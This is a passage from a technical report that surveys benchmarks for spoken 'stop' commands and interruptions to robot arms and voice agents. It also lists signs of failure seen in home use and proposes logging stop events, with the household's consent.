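| Xiao and Cossovich | Spoken "stop" to a real arm | Successful stops and median delay | False alarms, noise and resuming |
| Liu and colleagues (VITA-E) | Spoken requests to a real humanoid | Stops and task switches | Time to standstill, false alarms and noise |
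| Sangchai and colleagues | Spoken "stop" to a real arm | Recognition of task commands and "stop" | False alarms, noise and the other three readings |
| Cao and colleagues | Speech to a talking robot | Type of interruption and success of the response | Physical tasks |
| Stoyanchev and colleagues | Typed requests between simulated actions | Correct plans at each point in a task | Speech, halts and pauses |
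| Thierauf and colleagues | Written corrections in a survey | Agreement between people and the system | People watching a moving robot |
| Jiang and colleagues | New instructions during simulated movements | Success by type and timing of the change | Speech and false alarms |
| *DeRail* | New instructions during simulated and real movements | Success by timing of the change | Speech and false alarms |
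| Liu and colleagues (navigation) | New tasks between simulated ones | Success on the inserted and resumed tasks | Speech and interrupted movements |

None of these tests gives a false-alarm rate per hour, and none with a real robot compares all four readings. Only small tests include speech. Jiang and colleagues planned 10,000 trials for each of 13 model configurations. Average success was 95.8% on the original object-handling tasks but 1.6% when the instruction switched to a different object midway. These results show how well models can change course, but not whether a robot would hear the request over a running tap.

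As of late 2026, there seems to be no finished benchmark of spoken interruptions to moving robots, at least among research preprints. The closest proposal is probably *Towards an Extensible Benchmark for Spoken Dialogue with Social Robots* (Kennington, Mead and colleagues, 2026). In it, a robot that can see the finished pattern of a puzzle tells a person how to assemble it, and a team could count interruptions, among other things. The robot doesn't handle anything in the basic version, but possible extensions have it move the pieces, or add motor noise and alarms. The proposal has no results yet.

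Tests of voice agents are more developed than tests of robots. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, lists the benchmark FD-Bench, which measures successful interruptions, response delays and interruptions set off by noise. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) uses another benchmark, which tests real interruptions and backchannels separately and measures how long the model takes to stop talking. A robot benchmark could use these measures and also measure the arm's movement.

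### Signs of failure in use

Once a robot is in someone's home, nobody labels its mistakes, but people's reactions reveal many of them.

| What people do | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Repeat the command or say it louder | The robot missed it or was slow to stop |
| Reach for the power switch | The robot missed a command, or people no longer trust it to listen |
| Say "carry on" straight after a stop | Nobody had interrupted |
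| Restart the task by hand | The robot lost its place or treated a pause as an abort |
| Put the glass back themselves | The robot misread a step correction |
| Use the button and no longer speak | Spoken commands have failed too often |

In the study by Cao and colleagues, the robot kept talking after four interruptions it had misclassified. Each time, the person tried again and the second attempt worked. The team counted these second attempts as four more successes, which is reasonable for a conversation, but with a moving arm the first attempt matters most. One participant gave up mid-sentence and tried again five seconds later, by which time an arm could have put the glass in the sink.

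When someone repeats a word, checking whether the arm was still moving normally or had started again at that moment is better than assuming the robot failed, because frightened people often say "stop, stop, stop" in one breath.

A detector can't log a word it failed to recognise, so the robot needs a short rolling recording. The robot could save the last 15 seconds whenever it stops, someone presses a button or restarts a task, or a word scores just below the threshold. Saving a few clips at random would also help find people who gave up after one attempt. The household has to agree to the recording, and the clips should stay on the robot unless someone chooses to share them.

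For each event, the log should contain:

1. the audio and the detector's scores, including those below the threshold;
2. the times of the word, its detection, the braking command and standstill, all from the same clock;
3. the phase of the task, the arm's speed, what the gripper held and whether anyone was within reach;
4. the estimated chance of each reading, the one the robot chose, and any question and answer;
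5. who released the robot and what people did in the next minute;
6. the software version, model and thresholds in use.

If each home produces two real stops a day, collecting 300 stops would take 150 days with one home or 15 days with ten. Reviewers still have to listen to the clips, and ten homes provide only a few dozen voices. When the team changes the detector or the language model, it can replay the saved clips to see which decisions change, but it has to measure the time to standstill again on a real arm.
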